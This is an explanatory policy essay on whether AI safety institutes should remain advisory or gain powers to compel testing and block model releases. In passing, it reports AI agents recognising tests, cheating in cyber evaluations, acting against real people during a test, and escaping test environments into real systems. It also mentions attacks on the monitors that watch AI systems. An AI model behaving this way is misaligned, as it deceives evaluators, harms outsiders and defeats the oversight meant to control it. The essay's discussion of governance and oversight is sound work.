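# Should AI safety institutes stay advisory or gain enforcement powers?

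## What AI safety institutes do and what powers they have

AI safety institutes are government bodies that test advanced AI models and research their risks. The United Kingdom founded the first in November 2023. The United States, Japan and other countries set up their own, and the European Union gave similar work to an office inside the European Commission. Most institutes test models under voluntary agreements with the companies that build them, and most cannot block the release of a model they consider dangerous. Governments, companies and researchers disagree about whether this should change. Some want institutes to stay advisory, arguing that companies cooperate more readily with testers who cannot punish them. Others want institutes to have legal powers, arguing that testers without them depend on the goodwill of companies that profit from releasing the models. Still others would keep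 institutes as testers and give enforcement powers to a separate regulator.

The models at issue are "frontier models", the most capable general-purpose AI systems at any given time. They gain their abilities from training on enormous quantities of data rather than having them programmed individually, so even the developer has to test the finished model to learn what it can do. A model that drafts letters may also find security flaws in a company's network or help with a laboratory protocol.

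Governments define frontier AI in different ways. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the institute's founding document, acknowledges that the term is contested and uses it to mean the cutting edge of the technology. It also includes narrower systems with a high potential for harm. The US government has a tighter category, the "covered frontier model", which depends on a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks.

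Britain announced its institute around the time of the first global AI Safety Summit, which it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The institute grew out of the research team of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which ministers had announced that April with £100 million. The institute's founding document gives the mission as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. Ministers objected that companies did most of the testing of leading models themselves, with no common standard of quality, and that no one outside them, including governments, could verify the results. They added that some tests require secret knowledge, about weapons for instance, which only governments hold. They also doubted that a government could write sensible rules for a technology it understood poorly.

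The American body had a similar origin. President Biden signed an executive order on AI in October 2023, and the Commerce Department then set up an institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement and standards agency. NIST said in August 2024 that the institute was meant to advance the science of AI safety and address the risks of advanced systems. Japan put its institute inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, where, according to the OECD, it develops testing methods and safety guidelines and runs working groups with industry. The UK institute is now called the AI Security Institute, and the US institute is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's word for AI.

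According to its founding document, the British AI safety institute "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation."

### One release, from access to decision

Pre-deployment testing, in which an outside body tests a model before its public release, starts with the developer's consent. In Britain, that consent goes back to 2023, when the leading companies pledged to give the taskforce priority access to their systems. The UK government wrote that it would "seek" the same access for the institute. The AI Security Institute still lists priority access to top models among the benefits of working there.

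In the United States, companies consent by signing agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, which uses the centre's name at the time. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that the centre had by then renegotiated the two older agreements to fit the Trump administration's priorities.

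Once inside, the testers look for particular kinds of trouble. The UK government named four at the start:

- dual-use capabilities, such as help with cybercrime or with chemical and biological weapons
- effects on society, such as manipulation and bias
- the strength of the model's safeguards
- abilities that could lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving an operator or copying itself to other machines

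The US centre has a shorter list. Its current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*, is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

Much of the work involves trying to make the model misbehave. Testers attack the whole system, by hand or with automated tools, or examine one safeguard closely. They also measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from the model's help. For example, they might compare how far novices get with a dangerous task using the model and using only a search engine. The methods are still unsettled. On 24 November 2026 the US centre published a draft on how to run such studies, and NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on it until late February.

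Tests of this kind are much better at showing that a model can do something than that it cannot, because a better prompt or set of tools may draw out an ability the testers missed. The UK government acknowledged this in 2023 and limited the institute's remit accordingly. It wrote that the evaluations would not be a pass/fail test, and that the institute would not certify any system as safe and would "not hold responsibility for any release decisions".

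The institute reports its findings to the developer and, where it can do so securely, to ministers, regulators and allied governments. The developer may then fix a safeguard, postpone the launch, limit who gets the model, or go ahead as planned. The founding document mentions processes, then still in preparation, for companies to act on risks that governments identified, but it does not make them mandatory.

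American developers now have a second channel for government testing, which mostly bypasses the US centre. President Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to design a voluntary framework for testing models before release. The Commerce Department, which houses the centre, has only a consulting role. A developer can ask whether its unfinished model counts as a covered frontier model, and the director of the NSA decides after classified tests. If it does, the developer can give the government access for "up to 30 days" before the model goes to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure.

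The order's wording sets a maximum but no minimum, so a company that offered three days would comply. The White House completed the final framework in August but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so it is hard for outsiders to know whether it asks for more. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria cover too few models, or if the review is too short to find the risks.

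### The release as a control loop

The work of Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, helps show what is missing from this sequence. She studies accidents in complex systems such as aircraft, spacecraft and medical machines, and treats safety as a problem of control. In her view, an accident can happen even when every part works as designed, because nobody kept the whole process within safe limits.

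A controller in this sense needs a goal, a model of the process, feedback, and control actions. For safety, the goal is a limit that the process must not cross. The model represents the current state of the process, and feedback keeps it accurate. *A Systematic and Semi-Automatic Safety-Based Test Case Generation Approach* (2016) takes the requirement for a model from Leveson's 2011 book. Control actions change what the process does. *Systems-theoretic Safety Assessment of Robotic Telesurgical Systems* (2015) describes a surgical robot whose software sends commands to the motors to move the instrument. Sensors then return the positions of the joints, and the software corrects its model of where the instrument is before it sends the next command.

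*From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies the method to AI, allows the controller to be a person or an organisation as well as a machine, and allows controllers to be arranged in a hierarchy with the highest authority at the top. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) diagrams the governance of algorithmic tools in the same way, with control actions running down and feedback running up.

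The developer has the most direct control over an AI release, since it can retrain the model, add safeguards or cancel the launch. A government that wanted to control the release would oversee the developer and rely on the institute for information. An advisory institute has a goal, though minimising surprise is a more limited goal than preventing harm. It also has an understanding of the process, which its research keeps improving; the UK institute employs more than 100 technical staff. It gets feedback through access and test results. But it has very little control over the release, because it can only advise the developer, warn ministers and publish, and must then leave any action to others.

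The feedback also has a weakness, because the institute receives it only with the developer's permission. Under a voluntary agreement, a developer can withdraw that permission at any time, even if none currently wants to.

The comparison is imperfect because Leveson's diagrams come from settings where commands normally have authority behind them, and influence between a government and a company is less clear-cut. A developer that fears a scandal or hopes for government contracts may treat advice as an order. Advice can therefore work as a control action, but an unreliable one, and a diagram can't show how often it works.

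A regulator that could block a model but understood it poorly would stop harmless releases and allow dangerous ones. Those who defend advisory status fear that legal powers would leave institutes with less information, because companies would share less with a body that could use it against them. Those who want enforcement reply that this information protects nobody if the only party able to act on it is free to ignore it.

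### A ladder of powers

"Enforcement power" covers several powers, and a body can have some without the others. The table lists them roughly from mild to severe and shows which ones four bodies have: the UK institute, the US centre, Japan's institute and the EU AI Office, which both evaluates general-purpose models and enforces the EU's AI Act against their makers.

| Power | What it allows | Who holds it in December 2026 |
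|---|---|---|
| Ask | Request access, information or a delay | All four |
| Demand information | Oblige a developer to hand over documents | EU AI Office |
| Demand testing | Oblige a developer to open a model to examiners | EU AI Office |
| Set binding standards | Write safety rules that developers must follow | None of the four on its own; the EU AI Office enforces duties that EU legislators wrote |
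| Delay or block a release | Keep a model off the market or take it off again | EU AI Office, though developers need no prior approval |
| Fine | Make refusal or a breach expensive | EU AI Office, through the European Commission |

The three national institutes share the lowest level of power. Japan's "is not a regulator" either, according to JD Supra's *Post Election Japan*, and issues neither fines nor approvals. White & Case's *Japan’s first AI legislation becomes law* notes that the country's AI law contains no monetary penalties, which leaves such a body little to enforce with.

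The US centre works through voluntary agreements and standards, and its mandate includes guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. Trump's June order adds no compulsion, and under one clause, its section on frontier models cannot be read as authority for mandatory licences or permits. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September 2026.

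On 2 August 2026, the European Commission became entitled to use its powers over the makers of general-purpose models through the EU AI Office, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The office, which until then could only engage informally with these companies, gained the ability to compel them (Christoph, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, 2026). The powers range from requesting documents to recalling a model, and are backed by fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

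The European arrangement is milder than it looks in the table, for two reasons. First, the European Commission calls technical dialogue with companies its "first tool of choice" and keeps its legal powers for cases where dialogue fails, so the office ordinarily asks for cooperation, much as the British do. Second, although Article 92 of the AI Act lets the office examine a model and Article 93 lets the Commission restrict or withdraw it, the law doesn't require developers to get permission before a launch.

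The ladder ranks individual bodies rather than governments. A state whose institute can only make requests may have other agencies with stronger powers. The US centre, for example, had no power to make a company suspend access to a model, but the Congressional Research Service mentions that the Trump administration required Anthropic to do so for a model with advanced hacking abilities.

### Three yardsticks of strength

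A body's place on the ladder describes what it may lawfully do. Judging an institute's strength requires three separate measurements, and an institute can score high on one and low on another.

What an institute can examine depends on which companies take part, how long before release the testers get the model, and how much access they have. Some testers can only send a model questions, as a customer would, while others can study a version without its safeguards or read the source code, which Article 92 of the EU AI Act expressly mentions. Coverage matters as much as depth, because a thorough examination of one company's model reveals little about a rival's. The Congressional Research Service observed that the early American agreements left out some frontier developers.

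Another measure is what the institute can change. The evidence is what happens to a release after the institute reports, such as a repaired safeguard, a postponement or a cancelled launch. These results count whether law or persuasion produced them. An institute with the fewest powers in the table could score well if developers habitually fixed the problems it found, while an office with every power would score zero if it never used them and nobody expected it to.

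The last is durability, meaning how well the mandate survives a change of government, a hostile minister or a tight budget. The UK institute began with a ministerial policy paper and remains a directorate of a government department. Its founders promised to continue the taskforce's annual funding until the end of the decade, if the institute could show it still needed the money. Trump rescinded the Biden order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. The US centre survived, but with a different purpose. By November 2026 it had no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

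The EU AI Office is better protected because its powers rest on legislation that a single minister or president cannot revoke. But an institute does not need enforcement powers to be durable. A parliament could write its existence, duties and independence into law without giving it the power to compel developers to do anything.

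## The case for staying advisory

People who want institutes to stay advisory think that a tester without legal powers sees more than a regulator would, hires better researchers, changes its methods faster and works more easily with other governments. They think the power to stop a release would be little use to a body that had lost those advantages, because it would not know when to use it. Some would keep institutes advisory permanently. Others, including leaders of the UK institute, have defended the arrangement on the grounds that a government should understand the models before it writes rules.

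### What institute leaders and ministers have said

Three of the UK institute's leaders described its role in TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, said that only governments can legitimately make the pivotal decisions about AI. Ian Hogarth, the chair, called work on AI safety "a global public good" that no company or country could manage alone. Geoffrey Irving, then the chief scientist, said, "We want to preserve our relationships with labs."

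Irving added that a purely voluntary system makes such a relationship hard to avoid, so he was describing a constraint as well as defending a policy. Leung did not rule out stronger measures either. In November 2024 she and the institute's director at the time had written that testing gave governments "an empirical basis to decide if, when, and how to intervene". The institute was also drafting "capability thresholds", levels of dangerous ability that could trigger stricter regulation.

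Ministers have given weaker reasons. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said in September 2026 that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Narayan argued that Britain lacks the data centres and energy to build superintelligence, and that copyright law already makes it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. A lawyer Breese interviewed thought he overstated the law. Even if Narayan were right, most frontier models come from abroad, so a ban on building them in Britain would not settle whether a British institute needs powers over their release. In a letter to a Commons committee the same month, Narayan (2026) kept "the full range of potential interventions" open.

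The institute's current directors have given a better example of what advice can do. On 29 November 2026, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell warned in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they remained highly uncertain. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, called the institute "a global asset" and said his intervention had come partly from its advice (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

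*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) announced a Cabinet committee on AI, chaired by Burnham. It asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent testing by the institute, but it gave the institute no new legal powers. Defenders of advisory status can cite this as a strong example, because two officials with no authority over any company wrote a letter and the Prime Minister was acting on it within a day. The example does not show whether the companies will act on it too.

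### The October 2026 paper on best practice

The UK's AI Security Institute put its approach in writing on 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), which sets out the practices and controls it thinks companies need most urgently. The institute says it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wants to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort.

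The paper argues that AI capabilities have advanced faster than several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that some risks now arise during development, before there is a finished model to test. Nobody has a settled set of controls for that stage. The paper proposes that the institute, which has three years of testing experience, and the developers, who know their own training systems, work out good practice together. Formal technical standards could follow.

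This argument has some merit. A law written in 2023 would probably have focused on the release of models, because governments were focused on it then, and the law might now need rewriting. But the same facts are also a problem for the advisory side, because companies adopted the practices that have fallen behind voluntarily. The institute also has no power to mandate anything, so its disclaimer gives up no power.

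The plan from the beginning was to offer advice before making rules. Ahead of the Bletchley summit, the UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* encouraged companies to publish their safety policies, in the hope that they would learn from one another. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta published theirs. The UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* said that the processes were not policy that anyone had to enact.

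The US government has taken a similar course. After President Trump's June order, officials negotiated with companies over voluntary standards for releasing advanced models, according to *US in talks with AI companies over voluntary standards for new models* (Stan, 2026). The White House and several leading companies later released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which sets out a path to self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) called it "in many ways a positive step" but said it leaves other questions of governance open.

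### Companies speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them

Suppose a company is three weeks from launching a model and suspects that a determined user could get the model to help with a cyberattack. If the company shows the model to an advisory institute, the testers may confirm the suspicion and suggest a repair to the safeguard, which the company can make before launch. The company spends some staff time and suffers some private embarrassment, but it gets expert testing, including tests that only a government can run.

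If a safety institute were a regulator, its findings could delay a company's launch or support a fine. The company's lawyers would want to review everything before the testers saw it, and its engineers would answer only the questions they were asked. A law can require a company to hand over a named document, but it is much harder to write one that requires an engineer to mention a worrying result nobody has asked about.

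The negotiations of 2023 give some idea of what a government gains from companies' goodwill and what it gives up to keep it. According to TIME, the British government first asked for the weights of the leading models. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained network, and they are the companies' most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials dropped the request, privately admitted it had been a mistake, and concluded that good relations with the companies mattered more.

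The two sides then made a deal about secrecy. The companies agreed to keep no logs of the institute's tests and not to ask individual testers who they were, which made it harder to adjust a model to pass. The testers agreed to keep classified information out of the models and to ask about stand-ins, such as a harmless virus. They reasoned that a model able to give detailed advice about a harmless virus could do the same for a dangerous one.

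Cooperation has since gone further in some respects. In November 2025 the AI Security Institute reported on tests of an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and in July 2026 it described attacking the internal monitors companies use to watch their AI systems. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit the institute's pre-deployment tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* adds that the findings feed into daily dealings with companies and help them make deployment decisions, though the government is describing its own institute's success.

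None of this proves that companies were open because the institutes lacked powers. Companies may have wanted free expertise, or good relations with a government that might one day regulate them. There is also a risk that testers grow too close to the companies. Whittaker's *AI Safety Institutes* summarises a report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, which records the criticism that closeness to industry endangers the institutes' impartiality.

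The argument that companies are more candid with an adviser would fail if they told a regulator just as much, or if they also held models back from a body that could not penalise them. There are hints of both. Burnham told MPs that some people in the leading companies now think intervention is necessary, and they might be frank with a regulator too. In September 2026 the UK institute lost early access to new American models for 17 days after a request from the White House. Fear of British penalties played no part in that, so it is stronger evidence that the institute's access is insecure than that companies are not candid with advisers. But *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) notes that Anthropic had already declined to submit a model once in the preceding month.

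### Researchers prefer a laboratory to a compliance office

Staying advisory may help an institute recruit good researchers. Few people know how to test a frontier model well, and the companies that employ most of them pay more than a government can, so an institute has to offer something other than salary. A research post comes with early access to new models, hard problems and the freedom to publish. A post in a compliance office is more likely to involve checking documents against a rule and preparing evidence that will survive an appeal. If good researchers join an advisory institute, it finds more flaws, and companies take its findings more seriously and give it more to examine, which attracts more researchers.

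The UK institute does look like a laboratory. It has published in *Science*, released its testing software for anyone to use, and presented papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It hired well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count bringing talent into government, at lower salaries than the private sector pays, among its main achievements. In October 2024 Irving wrote a post on the institute's site explaining why he had joined and why other technical people should.

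It is less clear that these people came because the institute had no powers. They may have come for the mission, the research money or the chance to examine models before anyone else. A legal right to test every frontier model would strengthen that last attraction. Defenders of advisory status have to show that enforcement work would crowd out research, and that a government could not prevent this by giving the two jobs to different teams.

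If a body with enforcement powers recruited equally good researchers, that would be strong evidence against this mechanism. A steady loss of researchers from an advisory institute would be too, since it would suggest that the laboratory atmosphere is not enough to keep them. Irving has moved on, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), a witness list for its hearing of 13 October, describes him as co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution. One departure after some years of public service is weak evidence, and people leave regulators as well.

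### No rule fixes the methods

A test built for last year's models may be too easy for this year's, or a new model may be able to get around it. An advisory team that notices the problem can change the test within days and use it on the next model. A regulator whose test is written into a rule has to consult on the change, amend the rule and treat competing companies alike. A company that spent months preparing for the old test might also challenge the new one in court.

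The UK's AI Security Institute has had to revise its methods often. By December 2025 it had evaluated more than 30 models, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025), and each generation exposed new weaknesses in the tests. In April 2026 the institute reported that an agent inside one of its sealed test environments had worked out the name of the organisation testing it and inferred the identity of a human operator. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. In July the institute reported cheating in all its evaluations of cyber capabilities. It also found that the usual limits on how much computing an agent can use change both the ability that a test measures and how fast the whole field appears to progress.

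An accident at the AI Security Institute is perhaps the best example of the flexibility of a voluntary system. In August 2026 the institute disclosed that AI agents had taken action against real people and organisations during a cyber test. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests, restricted the agents' internet access, introduced live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs the tests. By 1 October it could resume most of its work. If the law had required those tests before every launch, the pause would have meant either delaying every developer or suspending the law. The voluntary system avoided that choice, but it also meant that a company could launch without the tests during the pause.

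An advisory institute's ability to change its methods quickly would be much less of an advantage if a binding regime could change its methods equally fast. Parliament could allow this by requiring developers to submit models for testing and leaving the choice of tests to the technical staff. The objection to rigid rules would then apply only to laws that prescribe the testing method. Frequent changes also create problems for an adviser, because results from different months become harder to compare and developers may reasonably ask which version of a test to prepare for.

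### Foreign governments can cooperate without conceding jurisdiction

American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. A British order to delay an American model would raise the question of whose law governs the company, and Washington would have reason to object even if it shared the concern about the model. Comparing test results avoids that question because each government keeps authority over its own companies and can stop when it likes. The institutes can start by sharing methods, then run joint tests and, as trust grows, share access to models.

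Britain and the United States followed roughly this path. In April 2024 their institutes agreed to test models jointly, share research and exchange staff, and by the end of the year they had examined OpenAI's o1 and a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. In July 2026 they jointly assessed the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Britain's AI Security Institute has announced arrangements with France, Canada, Australia and Germany. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think Britain is well placed to act as an "honest broker" because the institute belongs to neither AI superpower. They also note that several other national institutes use Inspect, the institute's free testing software.

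The wider network has ten members, including Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore. It met in Seoul in July 2026, around the time it finished its first shared guidance on evaluation, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). A treaty on binding rules would probably have taken far longer than the guidance.

But the European Union belongs to the network too, and its AI Office has enforcement powers. This weakens the argument that foreign partners will avoid working with a regulator. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that Britain pass a narrow law and still advance standards through the network. A defender of advisory status can reply that sharing methods is easy, but that governments would be slower to share an unreleased model or a confidential finding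 with a partner who might use it to fine one of their companies. This is plausible, and members' willingness to share such things with the EU would test it.

The case for this mechanism would also be weaker if a foreign government obstructed an institute that had no powers. The White House's request in September 2026 came close to this. Britain had claimed no authority over the American models, but its testers still lost access to them. Advisory status therefore removes at most one reason for a foreign government to refuse access.

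### The science is too young for legal thresholds

The remaining argument is that a law allowing a regulator to block dangerous models would have to define the danger, set the level at which it becomes unacceptable, and specify a test that gives about the same answer whoever runs it. If the test is unreliable, even a pass may do harm, because the public and the developer's customers will take it for a guarantee of safety.

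People who evaluate AI safety acknowledge that their methods are limited. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading developers founded, wrote in its 2024 *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* that the measurement of AI safety was "still relatively immature", with little scientific consensus to draw on. The companies have an interest in saying so, but Irving, speaking from inside government, told TIME much the same in January 2025. He said the science was "not strong enough that we can confidently rule out all risks", and that some of the necessary experiments could only take place at the companies.

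Both the science and the models have improved since then. If a larger computing budget changes a model's score, a legal threshold has to specify the budget, and any figure will soon be out of date. The institutes that met in Seoul still had open questions about how to evaluate agents, the AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own.

Key terms are also hard to define. In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) considers proposals to ban recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that produces their successors. Lorica, who admits to being cautious about new regulation, asks whether a coding agent that improves a training pipeline would count, and who would decide that a model is safe enough for such work. Supporters of legislation face the same difficulty. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*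 (2026) calls for new powers over frontier AI, but the first of the ten gaps it finds in Britain's arrangements is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds.

Supporters of an advisory role would develop standards before legislating. Testers find out what can be measured reliably, companies try the practices that follow from it, standards bodies write down what works, and parliament can then refer to a standard that people already know how to meet. The early steps can be quick. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft have signed ten principles for responsible development, about two months after negotiations began. The companies could agree quickly partly because signing required little of them, and such broad principles are still far from a standard specific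 enough that an engineer's work could fail it.

The immaturity of the science is a good reason to avoid a legal pass mark. It is a much weaker reason to avoid a duty to open models to testers or to report incidents, since neither depends on an agreed threshold and a young science needs data even more. The argument would weaken further if independent teams began to get matching results from the same tests, and if those results predicted how models behave after release. It would also weaken if dangerous capabilities arrived before reliable ways to measure them, and the UK institute's directors warned the Prime Minister of something close to that in November 2026. Anyone who would wait for the science to mature therefore has to say what result would make it mature enough.

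## The case for enforcement powers

People who want to give AI safety institutes legal powers mostly agree that the institutes are good at testing. They object that if an institute finds a danger and the developer disagrees, the developer decides whether to release the model. In November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised the UK institute's work but pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the government and a company assess a model differently. It listed gaps in Britain's arrangements, including the lack of a legal right to examine models and the lack of a power to halt their deployment.

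Supporters of enforcement also think Britain has waited long enough. When the UK government founded the institute in 2023, it described understanding the risks as a first step that would "then inform our regulatory framework". Three years later, Britain still has no such framework for frontier models. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026), in The House magazine, described the institute as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grew louder. Some of those calls go much further than new powers for testers. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham to back a bill banning superintelligence, and the government answered that a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

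### What the critics have asked for

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research group on data and AI, asked for enforcement powers when the UK institute was six months old. Its researchers had spoken to dozens of people who work on AI evaluation, and its *Safety first?* (2024) describes several weaknesses in the tests. A developer can train a model on the test questions, or pick tests the model will do well on. It can also change the model after testing, so that the public gets a different version from the one tested. And a laboratory test of a model reveals little about a product built on it, because safety depends partly on who uses the product and for what.

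The voluntary system made these problems worse, in the group's view. Testers could usually send a model prompts but could not inspect its training data, and most of the leading developers had not given the UK institute the early access it asked for. The group compared this with medicine, where drug companies help regulators design clinical trials but the regulator decides whether a drug goes on sale. It concluded that testing is "only meaningful with pre-market approval powers underpinned by statute", and asked for the power to:

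- compel companies to hand over models, training data and documents, including details of their energy use, water use and labour practices
- block the release of models or products that appear too unsafe
- remove unsafe products from the market

The UK institute would share these powers with sector regulators. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated that effective safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year to run, and suggested that industry fees or levies might be needed to fund the UK institute.

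The two halves of this critique are in some tension. If developers can game the tests, and the tests reveal little about real products, a regulator with a veto would often be using it on poor evidence. The group answers that approval powers give regulators the leverage to demand better evidence. This is convincing for training data, which testers could inspect if the law let them. It is less convincing for the harder problem of deciding how much danger is too much, because a veto does not supply a better measure of danger. The group seems to have become more cautious on this point. According to ITPro's *AI safety tests inadequate, says Ada Lovelace Institute*, a later report recommended giving regulators "the possibility of blocking releases". MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) records that by July 2026 the group wanted a dedicated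 regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harms.

ControlAI, a campaign group concerned about human extinction from advanced AI, proposes making the UK institute the regulator. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* sets out three licences. A developer would need a training licence for any model that takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train, and would have to submit plans for managing the model's risks, including how to shut it down. Data centres and cloud providers capable of more than 10¹⁷ operations per second would need a compute licence, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. Companies building applications on a licensed model would need an application licence, which they would get automatically if they added no significant capabilities.

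A data centre at the threshold for a compute licence would have to run continuously for just over three years to reach the threshold for a training licence. ControlAI's proposal would therefore require licences for sites much too small to train a frontier model quickly on their own, presumably because a developer could combine several of them.

The regulator could also enforce prohibitions on models of any size. ControlAI proposes banning systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks, escape their designated environment, or improve other AI systems, as well as systems whose developers cannot make a robust case that their dangerous capabilities are under control. A new AI Security Board would set the thresholds and could order the shutdown of a model or application.

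These powers are much broader than a veto over releases, since they begin before training. That is an advantage if the worst risks arise while a model is still inside the company. But ControlAI's ban on AI that improves AI would be very disruptive, because on a strict reading it would outlaw the way the leading companies already work. In the letter that Burnham read to MPs, the UK institute's directors said that AI companies "are now using AI to build their next models", according to Byrne's transcript.

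ControlAI wrote that the government had already promised to make the institute a statutory body. But a statutory body need not be a regulator, and ministers have since shown little interest in making the institute one. When Baroness Lloyd of Effra was asked in October 2025 whether it would gain binding regulatory functions, she answered that most AI should be regulated at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). A minister gave MPs much the same answer in May 2026 and mentioned new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act (Westminster Brief, *Artificial Intelligence*). Regulation at the point of use makes sense for hospitals and banks, which will obey the rules for their sectors. But it does little to stop a criminal from using a model to break into a hospital's network, or to prevent an accident at the developer before the model has any users.

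The American proposal is milder. Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to two senior White House officials on 13 October 2026 about AI models that had escaped their test environments and broken into the systems of real companies and governments. They argued that hundreds of such incidents, and possibly "tens of thousands", may have gone on for months without OpenAI's staff noticing (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*).

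The senators asked for the US centre to hire more specialists and lead the development of measurable safety standards, including standards for the environments where companies train, test and internally use their models. They also wanted the centre, the national laboratories and the Department of Energy to become federal testing sites, and universities and other qualified outsiders to be able to test models too.

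None of these measures would by itself let an official stop a release. A standard only binds a company if a law or contract attaches a consequence to breaking it, and Cantwell has favoured voluntary standards before. In February 2026 she co-sponsored the U.S. Senate's *S. 3952* (2026), and Paubox's *Senate reintroduces bipartisan bill to set federal AI standards and testing* quotes her describing its standards as voluntary. The letter is good evidence that politicians in both American parties want a stronger institute, but much weaker evidence that they want a regulator.

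### Advice is weakest when delay costs most

The main argument for enforcement, drawn from the comparison with engineering control, is that an advisory institute can detect a danger but has no power to correct it. Suppose an institute finds, two weeks before a launch, that a model would help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. The developer thinks the testers have exaggerated the risk, a rival is about to release a competing model, and a proper repair would take three months. The institute's finding is accurate, but it can't stop the release without the developer's consent, and it has to ask when the developer has the strongest commercial reason to refuse.

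Voluntary compliance becomes less reliable as flaws become more serious. A developer will usually accept advice that takes an afternoon to implement, but it has much more reason to dispute advice that would cost it a quarter's revenue, and the most dangerous flaws may well be the most expensive to fix. An institute could therefore have a long record of developers following its recommendations without knowing whether they would follow a very expensive one.

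British ministers have asked AI developers to control risks without being able to compel them. *Minister sets out AI defence plans at Imperial event* (Carrillo, 2026) reports that Narayan told developers in a speech on 12 October 2026, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system". No law required them to obey. Burnham's announcement in November had the same limitation. The Prime Minister's Office listed four guardrails, which include people being able to step in when AI goes wrong and independent experts being able to check how developers manage risks, but for now the government is asking companies to make this possible rather than requiring it.

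The developer often controls the information about its models as well as the response. Chris Painter, president of METR, which evaluates frontier models, told Congress in September that METR had investigated a hacking incident involving OpenAI's models at OpenAI's invitation. According to Johnson, OpenAI decides who tests its unreleased models, and non-disclosure agreements stop those testers from discussing some of their findings. In Britain, Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons committee, told Burnham that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe.

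A developer keeps most of the profit from launching a model early, but would bear only part of the harm if the model helped to cause an epidemic. Defenders of advisory status can reply that the company would still face lawsuits, lose customers and probably get harsh regulation, which gives it reason to be careful. But it may sincerely misjudge the risk. People who have spent a year building a model are not the best judges of whether an outsider's warning about it is exaggerated. Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in October that they had left over safety concerns, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Their resignations show that people inside the companies disagree about the companies' judgement, though they are too few to establish that it is bad.

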